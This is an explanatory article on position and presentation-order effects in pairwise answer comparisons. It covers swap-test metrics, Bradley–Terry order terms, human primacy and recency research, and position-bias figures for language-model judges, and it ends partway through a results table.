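# Position and presentation-order effects in pairwise answer comparisons

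## What is a position effect, and how is it measured?

In a pairwise comparison, a judge reads a question and two answers, then says which answer is better or, in some cases, declares a tie. A position effect, usually called position bias, occurs when the verdict depends systematically on where or when each answer appears. Suppose a judge picks the first answer, then picks the first again after the two are swapped. The wording of the answers has not changed, so either their positions or chance affected the verdict. Favouring the first answer is called primacy, and favouring the last is called recency.

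The people who compare answers may be experts, crowdworkers paid by the task, or chatbot users who vote between two replies. Language models, prompted or trained for the purpose, also act as judges and can produce more verdicts than any panel of people could. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, gave their crowdworkers 750 pairs for each bias they studied and gave most of their model judges 5,250, each in both orders. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 model judges in five weeks.

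Developers and researchers use the verdicts mainly to rank systems and to train them. To rank systems, they convert wins and losses into a win rate or a rating and publish a leaderboard. To train a system, they fit a reward model, a program that learns from many verdicts to predict which answer a judge would prefer, and use its scores to steer the training of another language model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) cites both uses as the reason to care whether a judge gives the same verdict when asked again. Programmers have added a third use. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes software agents in which a model judge ranks candidate patches before anyone compiles or tests them.

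A judge's preference for one position can distort results when the chosen answers are not balanced across positions. The RewardBench benchmark has 2,981 answer pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. Its labels always put the chosen answer in position A, so a judge that always replied "A" would agree with every label. Norman and colleagues randomised the positions before running their judges on it.

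### Order, place and label

"The first answer" can mean the answer the judge reads first, the one placed first on a screen or in a prompt, or the one with the first label, such as "A". With human judges, these can easily be different answers. A rater who sees two answers side by side may start with the one on the right because it is shorter, and so read answer A, on the left, second. In a taste test, the samples may have a tasting order but no layout.

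A language model receives the prompt as a single string of text, so an answer's place and its reading order are the same. The answer's label is a separate factor, which experimenters have handled in different ways. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had their model judges reply A for whichever answer came first and B for whichever came second. A judge that tends to produce the letter A would therefore give the same results as one that favors the earlier answer. Koo and colleagues called the answers "System Star" and "System Square". By their description, System Star came first in one run and System Square in the other, and each answer kept its name. A judge that favors the word "Star" would pick the same answer both times, which would look like a consistent preference for its content.

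To separate the effects of label and place, an experimenter has to vary them independently, which takes four prompts per pair instead of the two needed to test order alone. Most studies don't do this, so they measure the effect of the slot, meaning the place together with its label.

### The swap test

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of model judges, called GPT-3.5 twice on each question to get two similar answers, then checked which position the judges favored. All the judges showed a strong position bias, most of them toward the first slot. Near-identical answers are the hardest to choose between, though, so a judge's performance on them is weak evidence of how it compares a good answer with a bad one.

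The standard procedure is a swap test, which works on any pair. The judge sees the pair twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time. Shi and colleagues hid the names of the models that had written the answers, kept the question and instructions fixed, and exchanged only the two texts. Before comparing the two verdicts, the experimenter has to convert them from positions to answers, because "A" in the reversed prompt is a vote for the answer that was B in the original. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) write out this conversion as an explicit step in *BayesJudge*. Skipping it would make every consistent preference look like a flip.

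If the judge may not declare a tie, the pair either keeps its winner or flips. A flip means that the judge names a different winner after the reversal, and it can happen in just two ways: the first slot wins both times, or the second slot does. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *F* the number that go to the first slot twice and *S* the number that go to the second slot twice. Position consistency is the share of pairs with the same outcome in both orders:

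$$\text{position consistency}=\frac{n-F-S}{n}$$

Net lean measures direction. It is the share of all verdicts that go to the first slot, minus one half. Each pair yields two verdicts. A pair that keeps its winner gives one verdict to each slot, a first-first pair gives two to the first slot, and a second-second pair gives it none. So

$$\text{net lean}=\frac{(n-F-S)+2F}{2n}-\frac{1}{2}=\frac{F-S}{2n}$$

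Values range from −0.5 to +0.5, where positive values mean primacy and negative values mean recency. Norman and colleagues report the absolute value as "position bias".

Shi and colleagues proposed a different measure of direction, the preference-fairness score. They start from the raw quantity

$$PF_{raw}=S\cdot\frac{S}{F+S}-F\cdot\frac{F}{F+S}$$

in which each count of flips is weighted by its share of all flips. They then rescale the result so that −1 stands for a judge that picks the first slot every time, +1 for a judge that picks the second slot every time, and 0 for a fair one. The construction was meant to improve on the older habit of dividing each count by the number of pairs, which they thought too sensitive to the size of the dataset. But a little algebra undoes most of it. The numerator S² − F² factors into (S − F)(S + F), the denominator cancels, and what remains is S − F. Since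 the extremes are −n and +n, the rescaled score is

$$PF=\frac{S-F}{n}$$

The fairness score is the difference between the two older ratios, and without ties it equals minus two times the net lean. A positive fairness score means recency, while a positive net lean means primacy.

### One hundred pairs

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. The same answer wins both times in 70 pairs, so position consistency is 0.70. The answer in the first slot wins both times in 22 pairs, and the answer in the second slot does in 8. The first slot therefore receives 70 + 44 = 114 of the 200 verdicts, a share of 0.57, so the net lean is +0.07 above an even split. The fairness score is (8 − 22)/100 = −0.14.

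Suppose another judge also keeps its winner in 70 pairs but splits its flips 15 and 15. It has the same consistency, no net lean and a fairness score of zero. The consistency score alone cannot distinguish the two judges, but only the 22–8 judge would give a steady advantage to a system that was always listed first.

| Judge | Same winner | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Position consistency | Net lean | Fairness score |
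|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–8 judge | 70 | 22 | 8 | 0.70 | +0.07 | −0.14 |
| 15–15 judge | 70 | 15 | 15 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin (expected) | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the first slot | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 | −1 |

The net lean alone can also mislead. A judge that flips on all 100 pairs, 50 in each direction, has a lean of zero even though every verdict changes with the order. Consistency limits the lean to half the share of inconsistent pairs (0.15 for both judges with 70 steady pairs), but the lean can fall anywhere within that limit. In practice, Shi and colleagues found the same consistency on one benchmark, 0.70, for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but different fairness scores, +0.22 and +0.06 respectively. The most useful figures a study can publish are the counts *F* and *S*, which Koo and colleagues reported as shares, because readers can calculate the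 other measures from them.

Ties complicate the counting. If a judge declares a tie in one order and names a winner in the other, the pair is inconsistent but is not a flip, because neither answer replaced the other as the winner. Shi and colleagues count a tie plus a vote for the first slot as primacy, with the same weight as two votes for the first slot, so when such pairs occur their score no longer equals minus two times the net lean. Forbidding ties also loses information. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices alone are not enough to determine how often a judge would have called the answers equal, since a judge with many suppressed ties and a judge with none can produce the same split of votes.

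The other complication is that model judges sometimes give no usable verdict, because they ramble without naming a winner or break the required format. Zhao and colleagues found that one small model trained for code returned a usable A or B on about 99 percent of inputs, while a related general-purpose model did so on only about 44 percent. Consistency scores count only valid verdicts, so a judge can score high even if it answers few pairs. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached a consistency of 0.92 on one of the benchmarks that Shi and colleagues used, but its error rate was 96 percent, and they rightly marked the score as invalid.

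### Flips that come from chance

A flip points to a position effect only if the judge would have given the same verdict again on an unchanged prompt. For example, a judge could toss a fair coin for every verdict and see each pair in both orders. The first slot would win twice in a quarter of the pairs, the second slot would win twice in another quarter, and the same answer would win both times in the remaining half. The judge would therefore flip on half its pairs, even though neither the order nor the answers affected its verdicts.

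Koo and colleagues simulated random choice on their own pairs. It chose the first slot in both orders on 24 percent of pairs and the last slot in both orders on 25 percent, close to the theoretical quarter each. They used those figures as thresholds and called a judge biased if it went noticeably above them. That standard is lenient for a competent judge. In their study, GPT-4 chose the first slot twice on 17 percent of pairs and the last slot twice on 6 percent. Both figures are below the thresholds, but GPT-4 favored the first slot nearly three to one on these pairs, while random choice would favor each slot about equally.

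Chance can also produce lower flip rates. Suppose a judge has no position effect and picks one particular answer of a pair with probability *p*, whatever the order. Its two verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the resulting flips favor each slot equally often. With *p* at about 0.82, the flip rate is 30 percent, 15 in each direction. The 15–15 judge's record could therefore come entirely from noise. It could equally come from a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, and follows the first slot on 15 pairs and the second slot on 15 others. The swap test alone cannot distinguish these cases.

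What separates them is repetition stability: how often the judge repeats its verdict when it gets exactly the same prompt again. Shi and colleagues compute it by running each prompt several times, taking the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, and averaging over prompts:

$$RS=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\max_k |C_k^j|}{n_j}$$

Here *N* is the number of prompts, *n_j* the number of runs of prompt *j*, and |C_k^j| the number of those runs that returned verdict *k*. They require a high value before interpreting consistency or fairness. Their capable judges generally scored above 0.85 and the best above 0.95, so they conclude that the position bias they saw was not random variation.

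The conclusion is right for the best judges, but the stability scale makes every judge look more consistent than it is. Each prompt was run three times, and with two possible verdicts the most common one cannot have a share below two thirds. Even a fair coin averages 0.75. A judge that picks one answer with probability *p* has an expected stability (*RS*) of 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) over three runs, and noise alone makes it flip at the rate 2*p*(1 − *p*). The flip rate to expect from chance, with three runs and no ties, is therefore 2(1 − *RS*). At a stability of 0.85, that is 30 flips in every 100 pairs, as many as the 15–15 judge made. At 0.95 it is about 10. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 Turbo had stabilities of 0.95 and 0.96 on the benchmark where each flipped on 30 percent of pairs, which is well above the rate expected from noise.

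The number of runs matters, and so does the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. A stability score is hard to use if the temperature isn't reported. Shi and colleagues set the temperature to 1, while Norman and colleagues set it to 0. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1.

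High stability also doesn't guarantee quality. A judge that always answers "A" is perfectly repeatable but has the largest possible position bias. Norman and colleagues found high repeatability combined with strong position bias in two widely used judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and call this the consistency–bias paradox. It is not really a paradox, because repeating a prompt tests only for noise, and detecting position bias requires reversing the order of the answers. Checking repeatability alone would have missed the bias in both judges.

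Terms in this literature aren't standardized, and "flip rate" is the most misleading. Yagubyan asked two older OpenAI models to judge each of 29 pairs 50 times and defined the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differed from the majority. The average was 13.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Yagubyan didn't run a swap test but varied the order of the answers at random across the 50 trials. The flip rate therefore combines noise with any position effect, and can't be used as a measure of either repetition stability or position consistency.

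### The order term

Counts of flips describe what a judge did on one set of pairs. To say how far position pushed the verdicts, and how far the answers did, takes a model of the choice itself. The usual one works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one outcome divided by the probability of the other. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, 1 means about 73 percent and 2 about 88 percent. Let *s* be the quality gap between answers *i* and *j* as the judge sees it, positive if the judge thinks *i* better, and let *b* be the order term, the push toward the first slot. Then

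$$\ln\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)}=\begin{cases}s+b & \text{if } i \text{ is first}\\ s-b & \text{if } i \text{ is second}\end{cases}$$

A positive *b* favours the first slot and a negative *b* favours the second. The gap *s* is the difference in quality as the judge assesses it, which may not match any true difference. Removing *b* does not correct a judge who assesses quality poorly.

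Suppose answer *i* always comes first and wins 73 percent of the time. Its log-odds of winning are about 1, so *s* + *b* ≈ 1, but results from a single order can't separate *s* from *b*. The judge might prefer *i* (*s* = 1) and be unaffected by order (*b* = 0), or see the answers as equal (*s* = 0) and favor the first one (*b* = 1). It might also prefer *i* more strongly (*s* = 2) but favor the second position (*b* = −1). More data in the same order would make the estimate of the win rate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

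The reversed order decides between them. With *i* in the second slot, its predicted win rate is 73 percent under the first explanation, 27 percent under the second and 95 percent under the third. In general, write L₁ for the log-odds that *i* wins from the first slot and L₂ for the log-odds that it wins from the second. Adding the two cancels *b* and subtracting them cancels *s*:

$$s=\frac{L_1+L_2}{2},\qquad b=\frac{L_1-L_2}{2}$$

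Zhang and colleagues prove this result for a version of the model that also allows ties, with the constants scaled differently. They caution that a judge usually returns only a letter, without a probability, so a single swap test does not reveal L₁ and L₂, and estimating *b* requires many swapped pairs.

The simplest way to measure *b* is to show every pair in both orders, but *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is not strictly necessary. If each answer has a fixed score and *s* is the difference between two scores, *b* can also be measured from a loop of comparisons, each shown in one order only. For example, answer 1 is shown before answer 2, answer 2 before answer 3, and answer 3 before answer 1. When the log-odds that the first-placed answer wins are summed over the three comparisons, each score is added once and subtracted once, so the scores cancel and the sum is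 3*b*. A pair judged in both orders is the shortest such loop, and it has the advantage of not requiring an answer's score to stay the same from one opponent to the next.

None of this began with language models. In the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, each item has a positive worth π, and item *i* beats item *j* with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). The quality gap *s* is then the difference between the logarithms of the two worths. Davidson and Beaver extended the model in 1977 with a factor γ for the item presented first. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, state the result as

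$$P(i\text{ beats }j \mid i\text{ first})=\frac{\gamma\pi_i}{\gamma\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

and the order term *b* is simply the logarithm of γ. They had taste tests and sport in mind: a sample may win because the taster tried it first, and a team may win because it played at home.

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, describes an alternative to Davidson and Beaver's model, published by Beaver and Gokhale in 1975, in which order adds a fixed amount to an item's worth instead of multiplying it by a factor. The added amount has to stay within limits set by the worths of the two items, or the probabilities become invalid, and Bradley found this awkward. The multiplicative factor only has to be positive. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) gives another reason to prefer the factor: its value does not depend on the competitors' abilities, so it is easier to set prior expectations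 about it.

Bradley also remarked that under both models, balancing the two orders does not exactly correct for the order effect. With *s* and *b* both equal to 1, answer *i* wins 88 percent of the time in the first slot and 50 percent in the second, an average of 69 percent. A judge with the same view of the answers but no order term would choose *i* 73 percent of the time.

If the order term *b* is larger in size than *s*, then *s* + *b* and *s* − *b* have opposite signs, so the likelier winner changes with the order. When this happens and *s* is not zero, the judge has a fragile preference, meaning a real preference that is weak enough for presentation order to reverse.

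The model can also be used to estimate *b* from the swap-test counts. If the two verdicts on a pair are independent draws, the probability that the first slot wins twice, divided by the probability that the second slot wins twice, is *e* raised to the power 2*b*. This ratio doesn't depend on the quality gap *s*, so it holds for a mix of easy and hard pairs. For the 22–8 judge the ratio is 2.75, which puts *b* at about 0.5. If this judge thought two answers were equal, it would pick the first about 62 percent of the time. For the 15–15 judge, *b* is zero.

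That last estimate depends on the judge being noisy. If the 15–15 judge had a repetition stability of 1.00, the prompt would fix every verdict. A constant *b* could then produce flips in only one direction, toward the first slot if positive and toward the second if negative. Thirty evenly split flips would mean that position favored the first slot on some pairs and the second on others, with an average effect near zero despite large effects on individual pairs. A constant *b* is a simplification even in older fields. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) models chess with an order effect that depends on the players' strength, because moving first may matter more between strong players than between weak ones.

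## When do people favour the first option, and when the second?

The study of order in comparisons began with physical sensations. In the mid-nineteenth century the German scientist Gustav Fechner lifted pairs of weights, one after the other, and judged which was heavier. As Jamieson and Petrusic recount in *Presentation order effects in duration discrimination*, he made fewer mistakes when the lighter weight came first. This would happen if he underestimated whichever weight he lifted first, because the difference would then seem larger and be easier to notice when the lighter weight came first, and seem smaller when the heavier one did.

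Psychologists call this a time-order error. Under Fechner's definition, as Hellström gives it, the error is positive when a person overestimates the first of two stimuli relative to the second, and negative when the person underestimates it. Experimenters measure it by varying one stimulus until the person judges the two equal, then checking how much they physically differ. In three experiments on durations, Jamieson and Petrusic found negative errors, meaning the second duration seemed too long relative to the first. They argued that the errors came from perception and not merely from people's habits of answering.

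Negative errors are more common in the large literature that Hellström reviewed in 1985, but the sign varies. In *Time- and Space-Order Effects in Timed Discrimination of Brightness and Size*, Patching, Englund and Hellström (2012) had people compare pairs of visual stimuli and found that both the size and the direction of the order effect changed with the magnitude of the stimuli and the separation between them. Preferences vary in a similar way, with people favouring the first option in some experiments and the last in others.

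### Choices between two options

*First Is Best* (Carney and Banaji, 2012) provides the best-known evidence for primacy in pairs. In its first experiment, 123 people saw three pairs of options: two men selling cars, two women selling cars, and two teams they might join. Each option appeared for 30 seconds, and the experimenters randomised which came first. Participants then rated their preferences and took an Implicit Association Test, which uses reaction times to infer preferences. Responding faster when "Lisa" is paired with words for "better" than when "Lori" is counts as an automatic preference for Lisa.

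Reaction times favored the salesperson who came first (effect size *r* = .38, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), but stated preferences showed no order effect (*p* = .78). A participant could associate the first salesperson with "better" and still report no preference. A pairwise verdict resembles a stated preference much more than a reaction time.

In the second experiment, an experimenter at a Boston train station placed two similar pieces of bubble gum on a clipboard, one just after the other, and let each of 207 adults take one. The experimenters balanced which brand came first and which side it lay on. Among people told to choose within about a second, 62 percent took the gum that came first, compared with 51 percent of those told to think about it. Carney and Banaji conclude that being first influences quick, automatic choices and that deliberation can override this influence.

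The evidence that the rushed and deliberating groups differ is weaker than the evidence for primacy in the rushed group. The significance test covers 113 people, evidently the rushed ones, which leaves 94 who deliberated. With groups of that size, a gap as large as the one between 62 and 51 percent would arise by chance about one time in nine.

The third experiment tested whether coming first only strengthens a reaction, in which case an unpleasant option should seem worse in first place. Thirty-one people saw photographs of two men convicted of the same violent crimes. On the reaction-time test, they associated the first man with being the better candidate for parole (*r* = .36, *p* < .05). Their stated judgments leaned the same way, but not significantly. The result counts against that explanation, though the sample is small.

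A wine tasting produced a larger effect in an unhurried choice. In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) told people that they would taste different samples of one grape variety, then poured every glass from the same wine. Thirty-two of the participants tasted two glasses, with about 25 seconds for each and a 10-second interval, and then named their favorite. About 70 percent chose the first. Because the quality gap was zero, this split gives the order term *b* directly, at about 0.8. These tasters had time to think, which fits poorly with the idea that deliberation removes primacy, although there was no real difference for them to find.

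In another experiment on pairs, whether people favoured the first or second option depended on what they did just before choosing. Mayer, Karny and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI collaboration*, had 93 people play a game in which they worked with a computer-controlled partner to intercept moving targets. In each of two blocks, participants played one three-minute round with each of two partners, then said which they preferred. They tended to choose the first partner in the block where they filled in a questionnaire about both partners before choosing, and the second in the block where they chose straight after the second round. In an earlier experiment with 287 people, where the questionnaire always came before the choice, participants also tended to choose the first partner.

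Mayer and colleagues estimated these order effects as the constant, or order term, in a Bradley–Terry model of the choices that also included differences in how the partners had performed or how people had rated them. Their explanation is that the latest experience dominates an immediate choice, while an intervening task shifts attention back to the first. But the questionnaire that filled the delay made people rate each partner on eight qualities, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that rating from the effect of the delay.

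### Longer sequences

Much of the research on order uses sequences of three or more options, and the results differ from those for pairs. Mantonakis and colleagues gave the rest of their 142 participants three, four or five glasses of the same wine. The first glass did better than the second and third at every length. The last glass had an advantage only in sequences of four or five, and only among tasters who scored high on a questionnaire about wine. These tasters still favored the first glass, and with two or three glasses they favored it more strongly than the others did.

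Outside the laboratory, the direction of the effect varies. Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, cite an analysis of elections in which candidates listed first received more votes, and another of song contests in which later performers received higher marks.

The clearest field evidence for recency in tasting comes from a liquor shop in Wellington, New Zealand. In *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky when tasting options*, Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues (2018) analyzed records of 136 tastings, each with seven whiskies and about 30 people. The tasters knew the names of most of the whiskies but not their order. After trying all seven, they could taste any of them again before giving a final score out of 10. The last whisky averaged 8.59 and the middle one 8.16. Scores rose fairly steadily through the sequence, and the first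 whisky had no advantage over most of the later ones. Position alone explained about 4 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 18 percent for alcohol content.

The shop's manager set the order and tended to put stronger whiskies later. Quigley-McBride and colleagues adjusted for strength and age, and for the particular whisky, since many appeared at more than one tasting. They could not adjust for other reasons the manager might have had for saving a bottle for the end. Drunkenness is a less likely explanation, because people also favoured the last whisky when they voted for the best taste after the first small sips. Still, scores that rise over seven whiskies in a non-randomised order are weak evidence about which of two options a person would choose.

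### Memory and desirability

Someone who chooses at the end of a sequence compares a fresh impression of the last option with memories of the earlier ones. Li and Epley (2009), in *When the best appears to be saved for last*, argue that as the memory of an option fades, people become less certain how good it was, and their estimate of it moves toward the average for its category. A good option from earlier comes to seem less good, and a bad one less bad. People should therefore tend to choose the last option when the options are generally desirable, and the first when they are generally undesirable. Li and Epley report these effects in choices among paintings, audition clips from the television contest *American Idol*, jellybeans and women's faces.

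The same reasoning appears in a model of time-order errors that Hellström published in 1979. Suppose two options are equally good, with value *m*, and the average for options of their kind is *r*. The judge gives the first option's own value a weight *w*₁ and fills in the rest with the average, so the first option registers as *w*₁*m* + (1 − *w*₁)*r*. The second registers in the same way with weight *w*₂. Leaving out any fixed response bias, the apparent advantage of the first option is

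$$d=(w_1-w_2)(m-r)$$

If the first option has faded more, *w*₁ is smaller than *w*₂. For example, on a scale from 0 to 10 with an average of 5 and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, two options worth 8 register as 6.8 and 7.4, so the second seems better. Two options worth 2 register as 3.2 and 2.6, so the first seems better. If both are worth exactly 5, order makes no difference. A constant order term *b* cannot reproduce this pattern, because *b* would have to change sign between desirable and undesirable pairs.

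The pattern also occurs with just two options. In an experiment published in 1967, Koh played people pairs of musical excerpts that other listeners had rated equal in pleasantness. Participants tended to prefer the second of two pleasant excerpts and the first of two unpleasant ones.

Carney and Banaji's parole result fits this rule, since neither man was a desirable option. Their gum result doesn't fit, and neither does the wine result. The first option did better in both cases, although people who agree to take a piece of gum presumably want it, and Mantonakis and colleagues describe all their wines as good. People choosing gum had almost nothing to forget, because both pieces lay on the clipboard together. The wine result is harder to explain, but Bhui (2022), in *Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load*, points to a difference in procedure: the wine tasters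 only waited between glasses, which left them free to go over what they had tasted, while Li and Epley's participants did other tasks between options.

Bhui tested this idea by interfering with memory at different moments. In the first experiment, 67 students saw sequences of five abstract images and chose their favorite from each. They did a small letter task between images on half the trials and just waited on the rest. In the first half of the session, the task reduced choices of the first image from 25 to 21 percent. Chance would give about 20 percent, so the task removed most of the first image's advantage. Fatigue had a similar effect. On trials without the task, choices of the first image fell from 25 percent in the first half of the session to 18 percent in the second.

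In the second experiment, with 112 people, the letter task came after the last image and delayed the choice by about ten seconds. The last image's share of choices fell from 25 to 21 percent. These effects were small but in the directions Bhui had predicted from memory research, where distraction between items weakens recall of the earliest ones and a delay filled with another task weakens recall of the latest.

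But the memory tests in the same experiments did not match the choices. Distraction between images made people worse at recognising images overall, with no extra loss for the first. The delay before choosing barely affected recognition. People did remember their favourites better than the other images (68 against 53 percent in the first experiment), but liking an image could improve memory for it just as easily as remembering it could increase liking. Canic and Pachur also cite Bruine de Bruin's research on song contests, which found very similar order effects whether people judged each performance immediately or waited until the end. If forgetting were the main cause, waiting should have made the effects stronger.

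### The current favorite and its challengers

Mantonakis and colleagues proposed an explanation that does not rely on memory loss. Canic and Pachur later named it the pairwise-competition model. The first option becomes the favorite by default. The person compares the second option with it and keeps whichever seems better, then compares the third with that winner, and so on.

Canic and Pachur turned this description into a formula. With probability π, the person keeps the current favorite whatever the quality of the new option, a tendency they call choice inertia. Otherwise the two options compete on quality, *Q*:

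$$P(\text{new option wins})=(1-\pi)\,\frac{Q_{new}}{Q_{new}+Q_{old}}$$

For options of equal quality, the new one wins with probability (1 − π)/2. The 70–30 split between two identical wines therefore implies an inertia of 0.4. If every new glass has the same 30 percent chance of displacing the favorite, the chances of ending up as the favorite are as follows:

| Glasses | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
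|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.70 | 0.30 | | | |
| Three | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.30 | | |
| Five | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The last glass always has a 30 percent chance, because it has to win only one comparison. The first glass has to win every comparison, so its advantage shrinks as the sequence gets longer. The same mechanism therefore favors the first glass in short sequences and both the first and last glasses in long ones. Mantonakis and colleagues fit their data almost perfectly by also letting the current favorite's advantage grow later in the sequence, but they added that assumption after seeing the results. The model still predicted a small advantage for the last of three glasses, which the knowledgeable tasters did not show.

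Canic and Pachur ran 96 versions of the model 100,000 times each, varying the length of the sequence, the inertia and the spread in quality. Without inertia, there was no primacy. Making the first option the default favorite does not produce primacy by itself, because a fair comparison with the second option removes its advantage. When the options differed in quality, primacy grew and recency shrank, since a late option was more likely to be compared with a strong favorite.

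They suggest that experts have less inertia, which would explain why knowledgeable tasters gave later wines a better chance. The two-glass tastings contradict this, because less inertia should reduce primacy in a pair, and the knowledgeable tasters showed more of it.

For pairs, the model also can't make the second of two equal options the more likely choice, whatever the value of π. Inertia can only favor the first option or, at zero, neither. The model therefore can't account for Koh's results with pleasant excerpts, or for the players who chose their second partner when asked straight away.

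Inertia also differs from the order term in its effect when the quality gap is large. Suppose the second option is nine times as good as the first on the scale of *Q*. An inertia of 0.4 gives it a 54 percent chance of winning, because 40 percent of the time the person never considers its quality. An order term that produces the same 70–30 split between equal options gives it a 79 percent chance. Tastings of identical wines can't show which account is right, because the two make different predictions only when one option is clearly better.

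### Looking for what the other option lacks

The feature-matching account, which Houston, Sherman and Baker put forward in 1989, explains how people can come to favour the second of two options. It starts from the observation that people usually compare in one direction, taking one option as the subject and the other as the reference point. When options arrive one at a time, the second is the natural subject, because it is in front of the person, who compares it with the first.

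Suppose someone views two apartments. Both have a large kitchen, but only the first has parking and only the second has a balcony. The person disregards the kitchens because they don't help with the choice, then checks whether the first apartment has the second's distinctive feature and finds that it has no balcony. The parking gets less attention because the first apartment serves as the reference point, so the second apartment seems better. If the distinctive features are bad, such as a damp wall in the first apartment and a noisy street outside the second, the noise gets more attention than the damp and the first apartment seems better.

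Like Li and Epley's rule, feature matching predicts that people will favour the second option when the options are attractive and the first when they are unattractive. But the causes are different, and so are some of the predictions. If two excellent apartments shared all their virtues and differed only in their faults, fading memory would lead people to favour the second, because both are well above average. Feature matching would lead them to favour the first, because only the faults are distinctive. Feature matching also requires no forgetting, so it could operate with both options in view.

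The account depends on the direction of comparison, so the wording of a question can reverse the account's prediction. When people compare two printed words by choosing among statements such as "apple I like more than pear", the first word becomes the subject of the comparison. They then tend to prefer the first of two attractive things and the second of two unattractive ones, the opposite of what Koh found with music. The link between order and attractiveness disappears when people choose among arrows pointing to the preferred word instead of statements. Li and Epley's rule therefore describes options that people meet one after another, and may not apply to everything they read from left to right.

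### Two written answers, side by side

None of these experiments used pairs of long written answers. Two answers may appear on a screen together, but people still have to read one of them first. The Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice* makes a similar point about menus, saying that people have to process the items one by one and so show the same preference for the first and last positions as with items that arrive in sequence. Screen position by itself may matter less. In experiments with simple color patterns, people gave more weight to the second pattern when the two appeared in succession, but showed no reliable preference for either side when both appeared at once.

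The recency effect found in long tastings has little bearing on a pair of answers. Under the pairwise-competition model, the first of seven whiskies faces six challengers, while the first of two answers faces only one. The memory explanation should also be weaker for answers, because a reader who has forgotten the first can look back at it. But someone who votes on two long answers without looking back will remember the second more clearly, much like Koh's listeners.

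Keeping both answers on the screen so that people can reread them doesn't address inertia or the direction of comparison. A reader who is satisfied with the first answer may read the second only to look for a reason to switch, which would favour the first (primacy). Another may notice a helpful example in the second answer, look back, and mark the first down for not having one, which would favour the second (recency). Asking "Is A better than B?" may also produce a different preference from asking "Which is better?", because it makes A the subject.

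Carney and Banaji's results suggest that haste would push raters toward the first answer, but choosing a piece of gum within a second is very different from judging two texts, even for a hurried crowdworker. More thought doesn't reliably remove order effects. The whisky tasters could revise their scores after tasting everything again, and the last whisky still scored highest, though this may be partly because the manager chose the order.

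Experience may not help unless people also learn when they are wrong. In a 1978 paper in *Perception*, Jamieson and Petrusic had people compare durations of about 300 milliseconds. Extended practice did not reduce the order effects, but feedback on whether each answer was correct made them much smaller. Experimenters can give that feedback because one duration is longer, but a rater choosing the clearer or more pleasant of two answers usually has no correct verdict to learn from.

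## How strong is position bias in model judges?

Two studies from 2023 made position bias a standard concern about model judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested judges on pairs of similar answers. GPT-4 was the most consistent, but it picked the same winner in both orders on only 65 percent of pairs. Claude-v1 did so on 24 percent, and nearly all its inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that position bias can change how models rank. They had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Vicuna won on 66 of the 80 when its answers were in the slot ChatGPT favored.

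Those judges are long obsolete. Researchers have since tested dozens of newer ones and measured position bias ranging from almost none to almost total, sometimes for the same judge.

### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama series, all released before 2025, on two sets of questions. MT-Bench has 80 general questions in eight categories, such as coding and extracting facts from a text. DevBench has questions on software development tasks, such as describing a program's architecture. Each judge compared the answers of 30 models with those of an early Vicuna model on MT-Bench, and the answers of ten models with a human solution on DevBench. Each judge gave 7,040 verdicts on 3,520 pairs. Repeated prompts and comparisons of three answers at once bring the study's total above 150,000 verdicts.

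The table gives each judge's position consistency and fairness score (positive for the second slot, negative for the first).

| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.83 | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.79 | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.80 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.76 | +0.06 | −0.02 |
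| o1-mini | 0.76 | 0.84 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.76 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.70 | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.29 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.59 | 0.71 | +0.32 | +0.23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.23 | +0.18 | +0.75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.84 | +0.23 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.57 | 0.66 | +0.30 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.67 | invalid | +0.07 | invalid |
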